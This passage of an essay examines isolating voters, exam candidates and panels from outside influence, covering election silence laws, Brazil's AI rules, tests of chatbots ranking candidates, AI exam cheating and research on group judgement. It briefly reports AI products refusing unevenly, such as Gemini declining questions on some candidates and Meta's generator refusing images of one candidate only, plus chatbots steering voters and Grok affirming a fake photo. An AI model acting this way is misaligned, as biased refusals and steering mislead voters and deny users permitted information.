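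India's statute dates from 1951. According to LawStreet, the election commission proposed extending it to newspapers in 2016, and to newspapers, news portals and social media in 2019. Parliament has not extended it, but in April 2026 the commission told print and social media to observe the silence. New Kerala (2026) reported that the commission also said the silence covers synthetic campaign material. Because India votes in stages, a politician can legally give a speech in one district while people in another, where the silence has begun, watch it on their phones.

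Australia's law is the narrowest. It applies only to paid broadcast advertisements, and *Election blackout periods*, from the broadcasting regulator ACMA, confirms that online services and print are exempt. The rule was still in place in April 2026, when Free TV, the commercial broadcasters' lobby group, used its *Parliamentary Inquiry into the 2025 Federal Election* (2026) to ask parliament to abolish it. Free TV's members lose advertising money to online competitors at every election, so they are not neutral, but they are right that the law exempts those competitors.

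When new EU rules on political advertising took effect in October 2025, Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU, so campaigns in France and Poland can no longer buy them from either company at any time of year.

### Getting round the ban

French law also forbids anyone to publish results or estimates before the last polling stations close. On 22 April 2012, in the first round of a presidential election, many polling stations closed at six but those in big cities stayed open until eight. Pollsters therefore had estimates based on counted votes while people were still voting, and Belgian and Swiss news sites published them. People in France shared the figures in code on Twitter, using the tag #RadioLondres, named after the BBC's wartime broadcasts to occupied France. Dutch cheese stood for François Hollande, Hungarian wine stood for Nicolas Sarkozy, whose father was Hungarian,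 and the price stood for the candidate's share of the vote. Officials had threatened fines of up to €75,000, and Paris prosecutors opened an inquiry, but by then anyone who wanted the numbers could find them. Poles use a similar code on election days, sharing figures as prices at an imaginary market.

Broadcasters are easier to police than people who post online, because broadcasters need a licence. In *Prime TV Victoria breaches election blackout rules* (2025), the Australian regulator ACMA found that one company had shown 23 election advertisements on the first day of that year's blackout. ACMA could trace every advertisement to that licensed company.

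India's published enforcement figures provide little evidence of how well election silence is observed. SCC Online (2026) reports that officials acted on more than 11,000 social media posts during the 2026 state elections and that, of 323,099 complaints lodged through an official app in about five weeks, they resolved 96 per cent within 100 minutes. These totals cover all kinds of breaches of campaign rules, over the whole campaign. As with jurors, they also omit breaches that nobody reported.

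### Who gets the last word

On the evening of Friday 5 May 2017, a few hours before the French election silence began, someone leaked about nine gigabytes of emails and documents from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign online. Just before midnight, his staff said in a statement that the attackers had mixed fake documents with real ones. After that, the silence barred them from campaigning on the matter. The next day, the commission supervising the campaign asked the media not to report the files' contents, and the main French news organisations largely held back. Macron won on the Sunday with 66 per cent of the vote. In 2025 the French government publicly blamed Russian military intelligence for the operation. The silence probably helped Macron more than it hurt him, because it limited coverage of the leak before the vote, although he led by enough that he would very likely have won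 anyway.

Election silence worked out worse for the target in Slovakia. In the last two days before the parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a fake recording circulated online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss buying votes from the Roma minority with a journalist. The law did not stop Šimečka and the journalist from denying it at once, but it made it harder for news organisations to discuss the fake. Šimečka's party came second with 18 per cent, behind Robert Fico's Smer with 23. The evidence does not support some commentators' claim that a deepfake decided the election, because Smer had led most of the polls and nobody measured how many voters heard the recording and believed it.

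Whether a ban helps depends on who obeys it. Suppose that without one, newspapers and broadcasters would spread a false claim to 20 per cent of voters, all of whom would also hear the reply. With a ban, the claim reaches 8 per cent through accounts that ignore the law, and nobody hears a reply. The ban then leaves fewer people deceived if the reply would have convinced fewer than 60 per cent of those who heard it. These figures are invented, and real ones would be very hard to get, but they show where the two sides disagree. Defenders of silence expect reputable outlets to spread late claims further than they can correct them, while critics expect the claims to spread despite a ban.

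French law separately forbids candidates from raising a new controversy too late for their opponents to answer, but this rule doesn't stop hackers or anonymous accounts from doing so.

Ireland sided with the critics and ended its broadcast moratorium in November 2024. Since 1997, the moratorium had barred radio and television stations from broadcasting anything that might influence the vote from 2 p.m. on the day before polling, according to the BBC's *No broadcast moratorium for Irish general elections*. Ireland's electoral commission, An Coimisiún Toghcháin (2024), called the rule "anomalous and open to potential exploitation" at a time when social media was widespread. The media regulator replaced it with a duty on broadcasters to take additional care on the day before polling and during the vote.

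### A silent day or a silent doorway

The US Supreme Court had made the critics' point decades earlier. On election day in 1962 James Mills, a newspaper editor in Birmingham, Alabama, published an editorial urging readers to vote for a new form of city government. Alabama law made it a crime to solicit votes that day, and the state's highest court upheld the law because it protected voters from last-minute charges and countercharges. In *Mills v. Alabama* (1966) the Supreme Court struck it down as applied to the press. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the law let people make any charge they liked until the last minute of the day before the election, then made it a crime to answer on election day, when an answer could still work. He also argued more broadly that the First Amendment exists largely to protect discussion of how people are governed, and that the constitution specifically gives newspapers,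 among other institutions, a role in that discussion.

An American state can't silence newspapers for a day, but in *Burson v. Freeman* (1992) the Supreme Court let Tennessee ban campaigning within 100 feet of the entrance to a polling place. Four justices found the ban necessary to protect voters from intimidation and fraud, which had been common in the nineteenth century. A fifth, Antonin Scalia, agreed with the result on the ground that the area around a polling place had never traditionally been open to campaigners.

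Supporters of the French or Indian approach can reply that a two-day pause restricts people very little after weeks of free campaigning. It applies to every candidate and stops the richest from outspending the others just before the vote. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on people voting after the pause. In Australia, according to B&T's *Free TV blasts election media blackout as outdated, illogical*, more than 4 million people had already voted around the time the 2025 blackout started, so it came too late to help them.

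### Measured effects

Researchers have measured very little of the effect of election silence. The best relevant evidence is about early results. Until a reform in 2005 moved their vote to the day before, people in some French overseas territories voted after the winner was known from mainland estimates. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller, Page and Torgler, 2015) used this change to estimate that knowing the result had reduced turnout by about 11 percentage points, and that those who did vote were more likely to choose the expected winner. This is a good reason to hold back results until everyone has voted, but it is not evidence for silencing campaigners, since they are not announcing a result.

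A field experiment in Texas is more relevant to advertising. Governor Rick Perry's campaign let Gerber, Gimpel, Green and Shaw randomise where and when it showed television advertisements in early 2006. *How Large and Long-lived Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011) found from daily polling that the advertisements greatly increased his support, but most of the gain vanished within about a week. If that is typical, campaigns should save their money for the end, and a blackout removes some of the most valuable days. But Australia's blackout lasts less than three days, so an advertisement shown on Wednesday night could still be influencing people when they vote on Saturday.

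Neither study tested a ban on campaigning. Its effect on turnout, on vote choice and on what voters know appears to be unmeasured.

### Silence for chatbots

Most silence laws are written for speakers who address the public. A chatbot answers one person who has asked it something, so it is doubtful whether the French ban on campaign messages to the public would cover its answer, and the Australian law clearly does not. No country seems to have a rule that silences chatbots only in the final days before a vote.

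Brazil has come closest, with two rules that its Superior Electoral Court (TSE) approved in March 2026 for that October's elections. From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, one rule bans publishing new AI-made content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure, even with a label, according to the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026). One of the judges, Dias Toffoli, called this "technological silence" in the TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026). Private messages between people who agree to receive them are exempt.

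The other rule forbids companies to let their AI systems rank candidates, recommend them or express opinions about them, even if the user asks. It is not limited to the last days before the vote. Bruno Bioni, a data-protection specialist quoted in Folhapress' *Nova regra do TSE proíbe ChatGPT de privilegiar candidatos* (2026), defended it by arguing that people increasingly use chatbots instead of search engines and that the answers could have a huge effect on their votes. But the rule also denies information to people who want it, which is harder to justify than turning off a loudspeaker outside someone's window.

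Weeks after the court published the rule, AFP journalists asked three chatbots for the best candidates, and all three gave rankings. ChatGPT named two politicians as "technically" the best, one of whom had already said he would not run, according to Swissinfo's *Chatbots de IA geram preocupação de influência antes das eleições brasileiras* (2026).

*Boca de IA* (2026), by ITS Rio, a technology institute in Rio de Janeiro, put the same dozen or so questions to seven chatbots in March and again in May. The average share of answers that ranked candidates rose from 66 to 78 per cent, the opposite of what the court wanted. But all of the increase came from Meta AI, which blocked election questions in March and ranked candidates in every answer in May, after Meta switched it to a new model. Without Meta AI, the average fell slightly, from 77 to 74 per cent. The definition of ranking was also very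 broad. A chatbot that declined to choose and then listed the leaders in the polls could still count as ranking candidates.

Later tests measured different things. Veja's *Ferramentas de IA sugerem candidatos e podem influenciar decisão do eleitor* describes a study in which InternetLab and two other organisations examined 1,679 conversations. Correio Braziliense's *Apesar de problemas, plataformas de IA tem cumprido normas do TSE* (2026) covers a study that OpenAI paid for. Exame's *O que acontece ao perguntar em quem votar para a IA?* (2026) covers a study by a Stanford laboratory and a Brazilian company that used more than 100,000 questions.

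| Test in 2026 | What it counted | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| ITS Rio, May | Any ranking of candidates | 36% (DeepSeek) to 100% (Meta AI) |
| InternetLab and others, August | Pointing the user to candidates | 4% (Claude) to 88% (DeepSeek) |
| OpenAI's commissioned study, September | Ranking, leaving out registered polls | 0% (ChatGPT, Grok) to 23% (Claude) |
| Stanford and Ranqia, published in September | Naming one candidate after hearing a range of the user's political views | About 20% across models |

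The chatbot that steered voters least also differed from test to test. DeepSeek ranked candidates least often in May but pointed to them most often in August, and Claude was at opposite ends of two of the lists. In the Stanford study, the models gave some kind of steer in about 1 per cent of answers when given only facts such as the user's age and income, but in half of them when given a range of the user's political attitudes. A voter who chats with an AI system for months has usually told it far more than that. None of the tests measured whether the answers changed anyone's vote.

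Regulators elsewhere have relied on warnings. Shortly before the October 2025 election in the Netherlands, the Dutch data protection authority tested four chatbots and warned people not to use them for voting advice, because they kept recommending the same two parties to very different voters.

Some companies have restricted their own AI products during elections, with uneven results. During São Paulo's 2024 mayoral campaign, Google's Gemini refused to say who two of the candidates were but answered freely about four others, according to Folhapress. *Nunes Marques suspende postagens ilegais contra campanha de Lula* (2026) reports that Lula's presidential campaign complained in October 2026 that Meta's image generator refused to make pictures of him but made them of his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Silence about one candidate is not neutral, because it can help or hurt that candidate.

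A chatbot can also answer late rumours, which silence laws tend to leave without a reply. In the last days before Brazil's first round, a rumour spread that Bolsonaro had a bill to strip Our Lady of Aparecida of her title as the country's patron saint. Supreme Court judges issued conflicting orders about removing the posts. Veja's *Como as IAs respondem se Flávio quer tirar de Nossa Senhora Aparecida* asked Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini about it, and all three correctly answered that he had no such bill. This was only one question, and earlier in the year Grok had said that a fake photograph of Bolsonaro was real. But a chatbot that refused every question about candidates would have left the rumour unanswered.

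Brazil's approach could spare an organiser of AI-free deliberation from having to watch the panel's members at home, since a handful of companies could switch off certain answers. But it would be harder to apply to a panel on AI values than to an election. Election rules can refer to a list of candidates and parties, while the panel might discuss honesty, privacy or how to treat the dying, and no company could block all of that without making its chatbot useless to everyone else.

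Brazil does isolate voters themselves while they are in the voting booth. They may not take a phone in, and the electoral court recommends that they bring their candidates' numbers on paper, according to *Termina hoje prazo para realização de comícios e ações de campanha* (2026). They can still ask a chatbot beforehand which numbers to write down.

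## Supervised exams: keeping out a tool

Exams isolate candidates from help rather than persuasion, because they are meant to show what a candidate can do unaided. The purpose of the isolation is therefore unusually clear, and researchers can measure how well the isolation works.

### Cells, searches and watchers

China selected its officials through imperial exams until 1905. At the provincial stage, guards searched candidates at the gate and put each one in a small brick cell, open at the front, where he wrote, ate and slept during sessions of about three days. The compound in Nanjing had more than 20,000 cells. Clerks recopied every paper so that examiners could not recognise the handwriting, and officials locked the examiners in too. Some candidates still smuggled in miniature crib books.

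A modern exam hall has no cells but keeps most of the other precautions. Staff check identity documents so that nobody can send someone else in their place. They collect phones and bags, space out the desks so that neighbours can't read each other's answers, and walk around the room until the exam ends.

### What supervision changes

Before chatbots, people taking a test at home could already look up answers or ask someone. *A Meta-Analysis of Test Scores in Proctored and Unproctored Ability Assessments* (Steger, Schroeders and Gnambs, 2018) pools 49 studies with about 100,000 participants to estimate how much difference this made. Unsupervised scores were 0.20 standard deviations higher (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.31), which would move a candidate from the 50th percentile to the 58th.

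The gain was probably uneven. If only one candidate in ten cheated, each cheat would have to gain about two standard deviations to produce that average, enough to move a candidate from the middle of the range into the top 3 per cent. So when an employer or university takes only the best candidates, cheating can be very unfair even if its average effect is small.

Steger and colleagues blame cheating for the higher scores at home because the gap was significantly smaller on tests whose answers are hard to find online. Being more relaxed at home might also raise scores, but it should help just as much on those tests. The researchers suggest using unsupervised tests mainly for tasks whose answers are hard to look up. This advice was sounder before ChatGPT, since a chatbot can attempt a reasoning problem that no web page answers.

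Supervision does not always make a visible difference. *Comparing Proctored and Unproctored Cognitive Ability Testing in High‐Stakes Personnel Selection* followed 537 candidates for the Norwegian Armed Forces, who took one set of ability tests at home and two under supervision. The home results agreed with the supervised results about as well as the two supervised sets agreed with each other. But this agreement concerns the order of candidates, so it could hold even if everyone scored a little higher at home. Applicants who expect a supervised test later also have less to gain from cheating at home.

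In a study published in 2024, Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading secretly submitted answers written entirely by AI to unsupervised exams in five psychology modules. Markers failed to flag 94 per cent of them and graded them about half a degree class higher, on average, than real students' answers. Markers of such exams can no longer reliably tell a good student from one who did none of the work.

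Hamsa Bastani and colleagues compared maths performance with and without a chatbot among nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Pupils who had an ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher on practice problems than pupils without one, but 17 per cent lower on a later exam that neither group could use it for. A version designed to give hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and did not significantly harm exam scores. Ranking the groups by their practice scores would therefore have given the wrong order for how well they did maths unaided.

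### Back to the exam hall

Some professional bodies moved their exams online during the pandemic and had invigilators watch candidates remotely. One of them, the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), requires candidates to sit most exams in person again from March 2026, with exceptions for medical needs and places without an exam centre, according to Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026). PQ Magazine first reported the decision on 6 November 2025, according to its *ACCA withdrawal of remote invigilated exams makes the national newspapers* (2025). In Accounting Today's *ACCA to end remote testing*, ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, says that cheating methods were improving faster than the safeguards against them.

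The change means more travel for honest candidates. PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn* reports students' complaints that Northern Ireland has only one centre and that Devon and Cornwall have none. One student faced a 280-mile round trip. Some students planned to watch whether the pass rate fell in March 2026. A fall would suggest that some remote candidates had been cheating, but it could also reflect differences between people who can reach a centre and those who can't.

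In November 2026, days before South Korea's university entrance exam, the Suneung, the top scorer in the national tax accountants' exam confessed to using a hidden camera and an AI system. The government responded with the measures described in KSL's *Glasses, shirt buttons will be examined to stop cheating*. Supervisors inspected every pair of glasses, put stickers over shirt buttons to block hidden cameras, and handed any phones they found to the exam authorities. Emergency alerts set off nearly every mobile phone in the country to expose any that candidates had kept. Wi-Fi was off at the exam centres, a milder version of the Vatican's signal blackout during a conclave. International Business Times' *South Korea's Suneung Goes Into AI Lockdown* reports about 75,000 supervisors and 8,400 extra staff for 551,864 applicants, or roughly one staff member for every seven applicants.

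They caught 98 candidates with banned devices, compared with 83 in 2025 and 61 in 2024, according to the news aggregator Head Topics' *2027학년도 수능 AI 부정행위 98명 적발, 기술적 감독체계 시급* (2026). The education ministry classed only five of the 98 as having used a device to cheat. The alerts alone exposed 49 phones, so the increase may reflect better searching rather than more cheating. The count also excludes anyone who wasn't caught. Supervisors still had to find tiny cameras mostly by eye, and at one centre a Wi-Fi detector picked up more than 20 signals from nearby flats.

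The late changes were hard on candidates. Officials banned personal pens and erasers the day before the exam. At some centres the replacement erasers ran out and teachers cut them into pieces, as student reporters describe in OhmyNews' *AI 부정행위 논란·혼돈 속 수능 치른 2008년생들의 이야기*. The education minister resigned over the confusion three days after the exam.

### Switching it off for everyone

A government can also restrict the tool itself. During China's university entrance exam in June 2025, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and other companies disabled photo recognition in their chatbots during exam hours. This was a second safeguard, since candidates already had to leave their phones outside. It disrupted other users fairly little, because they lost one feature for a few hours on a few days. But it depends on the companies' cooperation and does not affect models that people run on their own devices.

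Some governments have cut off the internet instead. Iraq has done this repeatedly since 2015, often for a few hours in the early morning, to stop leaked papers from circulating before the exams begin. In 2018, Algeria cut the whole country's connection around the start of each exam, two years after leaks had forced hundreds of thousands of candidates to resit papers.

Shutdowns also harm people who aren't taking an exam. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution estimated that internet shutdowns between July 2015 and June 2016 cost Iraq $209 million and Algeria $20 million. Not all of those shutdowns were for exams, and the method is rough, based mainly on how long the shutdowns lasted and the size of the economy. Still, a few hours without card payments or online work in a country of tens of millions is a lot of disruption to accept to prevent leaks, especially when better control of the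 exam papers might also prevent them.

### Locking up the examiners

South Korea also isolates the people who write the Suneung. Each autumn, the Korea Institute for Curriculum and Evaluation (KICE) takes a group of teachers and academics to a secret location. Press accounts usually put their number at around 500. They give up their phones and may not contact outsiders. The Asia Business Daily's *"English Absolute Grading" Fails Difficulty Control as 19 Questions Are Replaced* reports that the question writers and reviewers stay for about 40 days in rented private accommodation.

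The setters of Korea's college entrance exam are isolated mainly for secrecy, since one leaked question would be worth a great deal to a private cram school. They still receive information from outside. The team checks 400 to 500 commercial workbooks, including some published during its seclusion, and drops any question that resembles one in them, according to The Korea Times' *Insiders expose flaws in Korea's college entrance exam* (2026). In 2026 the chair of the setters said that news of the AI cheating scandal had also reached them, according to Head Topics' *2027학년도 수능 영어 '안정적' 1등급, 사교육 배제된 공교육 중심 출제*.

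The English paper of November 2025 led to a dispute about how well this system works. Any candidate who scores at least 90 out of 100 in English gets the top grade, regardless of how many others do. Only 3.11 per cent got it, the lowest share since this form of grading began, while KICE had aimed for 6 to 10 per cent. KICE's president, Oh Seung-geol, resigned on 10 December (The Star, *Agency chief of South Korea's college entrance exam resigns*, 2025).

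The education ministry published the findings of its investigation in February 2026. According to The Asia Business Daily, the setters had replaced 19 of the 45 English questions, compared with one in Korean and four in maths. They were trying to avoid overlap with commercial materials, but the replacements left too little time to check the difficulty. The ministry also blamed how the setters were chosen. KICE had been drawing them at random to prevent corruption, without checking their expertise closely enough. Schoolteachers made up only 33 per cent of the English writers, compared with 45 per cent across all subjects.

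The ministry therefore did not trace the failure to limits on outside checking. Reviewers already in the building had warned that the paper was too hard, but the setters did not act on the warning, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *교육부 “수능 영어 출제, AI 활용”…‘난이도 조절’ 해법 될까*. The newly published workbooks, which came in from outside, added to the rush.

Isolation may still have contributed. A secluded team cannot test a late replacement question on pupils without risking a leak, so it has to guess how hard the question is. It can't easily consult outside experts about a question either. Gulf News' *Too tough to pass* reports that the academic who coined a word in the English paper later said it should not have appeared there. A ministry official also told The Asia Business Daily that security had made it hard to give the setters efficient support, such as AI.

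The ministry did not clearly explain why so many questions needed replacing that year, and gave no figures for earlier years, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *수능 불영어 이유는 문항 19번 교체*. The difficulty of the English papers also varied widely before and after that year's paper, as the share of candidates with the top grade shows.

| Year | June mock exam | September mock exam | November exam |
|---|---|---|---|
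| 2025 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 3.11% |
| 2026 | 4.13% | 15.5% | Results due 11 December |

The June 2026 paper missed the target even though the ministry had raised the share of teachers among the English question writers to half. A teacher writing in OhmyNews' *교사 출제위원 50%로 높였는데... 또 실패한 6모 영어 난이도* (2026) reports that only 10 of the 28 papers since the 2018 reform, including mock exams, fell between 6 and 10 per cent. KICE withholds, on security grounds, much of the data that might explain this, which makes the setters' work harder to assess afterwards.

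The ministry now plans to give the setters AI-generated text while still isolating them from people outside. Starting with the mock exams for the 2028 intake, an AI system on KICE's own servers would generate English passages, which setters currently take from books and journals. The ministry hopes this will reduce overlap with material from the crammers, who already use AI to produce hundreds of predicted questions, according to The Korea Times.

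### No answer key

KICE could tell that its English exam had gone wrong because it had a target to compare the results with, and examiners have an answer key for marking candidates. An organiser who kept AI away from a panel on AI values could copy every precaution used in a Korean exam hall but would still have no standard for marking the panel's answers.

Suppose the organiser randomly assigned people to panels with and without chatbots, then asked them all how strongly they agreed that an AI system should tell a dying patient an unwelcome truth. Suppose the people with chatbots agreed more strongly, by 0.20 standard deviations. Steger and colleagues could treat a gap of that size in test scores as bias, because the supervised score better measures what someone can do alone. A gap between the panels might mean that the chatbots had nudged people towards a company's view, or that they had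 raised a good argument nobody else had thought of. The experiment could show that the chatbots made a difference, but not which group had judged better.

An organiser could reply that the panel is meant to find out what people think without AI, just as an exam tests what they can do without it. On that view, the unaided answer is the one to record, whether or not it is wise, and an exam is a good model. But an examiner doesn't mind if a candidate learned algebra from a chatbot the month before, because the algebra is now the candidate's own. People disagree about whether a moral view picked up from a chatbot becomes someone's own in the same way.

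If the panel is instead supposed to write the best standard it can, there is no special reason to make it work unaided. Engineers who had to pass exams without a calculator use one at work, where what matters is whether the bridge stands, and people can check that. Some of a panel's work can also be checked, such as whether members understand how a developer trains a model or what a proposed rule would make the model do. An organiser could test members on those points with and without a chatbot and compare the scores. But two members could answer every question correctly and still disagree about whether the system should tell the patient, and the test would not settle that disagreement.

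## How isolation affects group judgement

A panel's conclusions about AI values can't be checked against a known answer, but researchers have spent decades studying how groups handle questions that can, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They have also run mock trials, where they can at least compare one jury with another. Most of these studies examine how members influence one another, and hardly any compare a sealed group with an open one, so their evidence about isolation is mostly indirect.

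### Independence is not isolation

Members of a group are independent if one person's mistake doesn't make another person's mistake more likely. Isolated jurors who spend every evening together in a hotel soon stop being independent. They are much less independent than people who vote by post after each reading a different newspaper, even though those voters aren't isolated at all.

Independence matters because of a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people, n, vote on two options, one of which is right. Each person has the same probability p of choosing correctly, and they are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

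P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of people who choose correctly, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. If p is above one half, P(n) rises towards 1 as the group grows. If p is below one half, it falls towards 0, so a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

Dietrich and List point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that real jurors don't meet the independence condition. All twelve hear the same witnesses, so a convincing liar can fool all of them. Suppose the evidence is sound in 80 per cent of cases and misleading in the rest, and each juror is right 70 per cent of the time when it is sound but only 20 per cent of the time when it is misleading. Each juror is then right 60 per cent of the time overall, but the majority of a large group is right much less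 often than Condorcet's formula predicts.

| Group size | Majority right, independent members | Majority right, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | 80% |

However many people join, the majority can't do better than the evidence.

Isolation can protect independence by keeping out a rumour that would mislead everyone. But it also leaves members with the same material and only one another to discuss it with, which can make their judgements less independent. They can't avoid this just by refusing to talk, because discussion and common information may be what makes them competent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, call this a fundamental tension between the jury theorem's two premises, independence and competence.

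### When members see one another's answers

For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues seated 144 students in Zurich in separate cubicles, twelve to a session, and banned phones, the internet and conversation. Each student estimated the answers to six questions about Swiss geography and crime, five times each, and earned money for accuracy. Between estimates, students saw the average answer, every answer, or nothing about the others' answers.

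When students saw other people's answers, their own answers converged and they became more confident, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. For example, suppose the true value is 100 and two people guess 80 and 130, an average of 105. If they then move to 100 and 110, the average is still 105. Their guesses are closer together, but the true value is now at the edge of their range instead of well inside it. Someone who asked them for advice would have more confidence in their average, even though it had not improved.

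The students saw numbers but couldn't exchange reasons. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), Navajas, Niella and colleagues asked an audience of 5,180 to estimate eight quantities, then let groups of five discuss four of them for a minute each and agree on answers. The average of just four groups' answers had 49 per cent less error than the average of 1,400 people's first guesses. People then answered all eight questions again. Their collective estimates improved by less than 3 per cent on the questions they had not discussed, so a second attempt alone does not explain the gain.

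A single group did not do significantly better than the average of five people's first guesses, and the benefit came from combining groups. Discussion brought the guesses within each group closer together but moved the groups further apart, so their remaining errors partly cancelled out. This is a reason to run several small panels and keep them separate, instead of isolating one large panel. The organiser could not average the panels' draft principles like numerical estimates, but could see which conclusions more than one panel had reached.

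Whether influence helps also depends on how people's first guesses are distributed. There were 198 murders in Switzerland in 2006. Half of the Zurich students first guessed 170 or less, but a few huge guesses raised the average to 838. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. Giving some members more influence than others tended to improve the group's estimate when a few first guesses were extreme, and tended to worsen it when the guesses were more evenly spread. So a dominant member can help or harm a group's judgement, even when the question has a correct answer.

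### Like-minded groups

When people who already agree talk to one another, they often end up with a more extreme version of the same view. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) recruited 63 people from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs, and screened out people who did not fit their city's politics. Small groups from each city discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and each person recorded their opinion privately before and after.

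Liberals became more liberal on all three subjects, and conservatives more conservative. On a ten-point scale, conservatives' average support for a treaty on global warming fell from about 5.1 to 3.0. Liberals' average, which had less room to rise, went from about 9.2 to 9.4. Members of the same group also disagreed with each other less than they had at the start.

One likely reason is that a group leaning one way produces more arguments for that side, so its members mostly hear new reasons for what they already think. Members may also want to look like good representatives of the group's view. Sunstein (2009) adds that separation from outsiders makes their views easy to discredit, so nothing interrupts the process.

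Deliberation can shift a group's judgement even when nobody chose the group for its politics. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) ran more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 people. The juries systematically awarded higher damages than their median member had favoured before deliberation, apparently because arguments for a higher award were more persuasive. When juries rated how severe the punishment should be instead of naming a sum, deliberation raised high ratings and lowered low ones.

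The Colorado groups talked only briefly and then went home, so their shift came from who was in each group. Isolation might make such a shift larger or last longer, but the experiment did not test that, and it had no mixed groups for comparison. A more extreme view is also not necessarily a worse one, and someone who thinks the Boulder groups were right about civil unions will think discussion improved their judgement.

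The danger for an AI-free panel begins with recruitment, because people willing to give up chatbots for two weeks may already distrust them. If the organiser accepts whoever volunteers, the panel could become more distrustful without hearing from anyone who values the technology, and its members might attribute the change to careful thought.

### What only one member knows

A group can make the wrong choice even if its members together know everything they need. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives an example with three members and two candidates, A and B. All three members know the same three points in favour of B and one in favour of A. Each also knows one further point for A that the others don't. Each member therefore sees three points for B and two for A, although the group as a whole has four for A and three for B. They can discover that A is the better candidate only if they share what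 they alone know.

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) had groups of four students choose a student president from three candidates. When every member had all the information, 83 per cent of the groups chose the best candidate. When each member had only part of it, about 18 per cent did. Members tended to discuss information they already had in common and information that supported their existing preferences.

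The effect also appears outside student elections. Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 studies in 2012 and found that groups whose information was split among members were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than fully informed groups. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three work out which of two professors was a nominee for a teaching award. The groups spent more time discussing information that everyone had, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decision.

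A sealed group depends heavily on its members volunteering what they know, because nobody outside can supply what they leave out. A hospice nurse on a panel about AI values may know how patients react to blunt news about their prognosis, but she may never mention it if the other members start by discussing honesty in general terms. A briefing paper that covered her experience would give everyone that information, much as Stasser and Titus gave every member of their fully informed groups all the facts.

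### How much the first ballot settles

Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel reconstructed the first ballots of 225 criminal juries in Chicago and Brooklyn by interviewing jurors after their trials. Their book *The American Jury* (1966) compares those ballots with the verdicts.

| Guilty votes on first ballot | Juries | Convicted | Acquitted | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
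| 1–5 | 41 | 2% | 91% | 7% |
| 6 | 10 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 7–11 | 105 | 86% | 5% | 9% |
| 12 | 43 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Of the 146 juries that started out split but with a majority, about 87 per cent ended with the majority's verdict and about 4 per cent with the minority's. Kalven and Zeisel compared deliberation to "what the developer does for an exposed film", meaning it brings out a picture already there.

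Later research has largely confirmed the numbers but not the comparison. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of real and mock juries and found that early majorities usually won. Sandys and Dillehay (1995) also found a strong link between early majorities and verdicts in interviews with former jurors in Kentucky, but many of those juries had discussed the case for some time before voting. *Juror Discussions During Civil Trials* (Diamond, Vidmar and colleagues, 2003) used video recordings of civil juries in Arizona. Juries that were not allowed to discuss the case during the trial deliberated for an average of 20 minutes before their first vote. Some persuasion may therefore happen before the first vote.

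A minority can also have good reason to give in. If twelve independent jurors are each right 60 per cent of the time and split nine to three, the odds are about 11 to 1 that the nine are right, assuming both verdicts were equally likely to begin with. The table can't show how many jurors gave in for that reason and how many gave in because they were tired of arguing. It also can't show whether custody makes people give in sooner, though New York's figures on deliberation time suggest no large effect.

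An organiser who wants to know what a panel's discussion adds should collect private votes before anyone speaks. Even when the initial majority wins, the panel has learned something if members of the minority can explain why they changed their minds.

### Talking before all the evidence is in

Courts have traditionally forbidden jurors to discuss a case, even with one another, until they have heard all of it, for fear that they will commit themselves to whichever side speaks first. Norbert Kerr and Jiin Jung tested this in 2018 by letting some mock juries talk between the plaintiff's case and the defendant's. According to Palo Alto University's *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation*, the discussion changed the share of verdicts for the plaintiff by 26.5 percentage points overall. Instead of committing themselves early, the jurors gave more weight to evidence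 they heard after the discussion, apparently because they felt they had already dealt with the earlier evidence.

Real trials have not shown such a bias. Arizona has let civil jurors talk during breaks since the 1990s, and Diamond and colleagues randomly assigned juries to the new rule or the old one. Plaintiffs won 64 per cent of the 28 cases where jurors could talk and 67 per cent of the 12 where they could not. With so few juries, though, the margin of error on that difference is about 32 percentage points, too wide to rule out an effect as large as Kerr and Jung's. Both findings may also be correct if the strongest evidence comes early in some trials and late in others, since extra weight on late evidence could then distort individual verdicts without favouring plaintiffs or defendants on average.

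In 11 of 20 Arizona cases, at least one juror who had taken a side aloud during the trial had changed position by the final vote. *Civil Jury Trial Discussions in Colorado* recommends that more courts let jurors discuss the case during the trial, citing 25 years of experience there, and argues that this keeps jurors more engaged.

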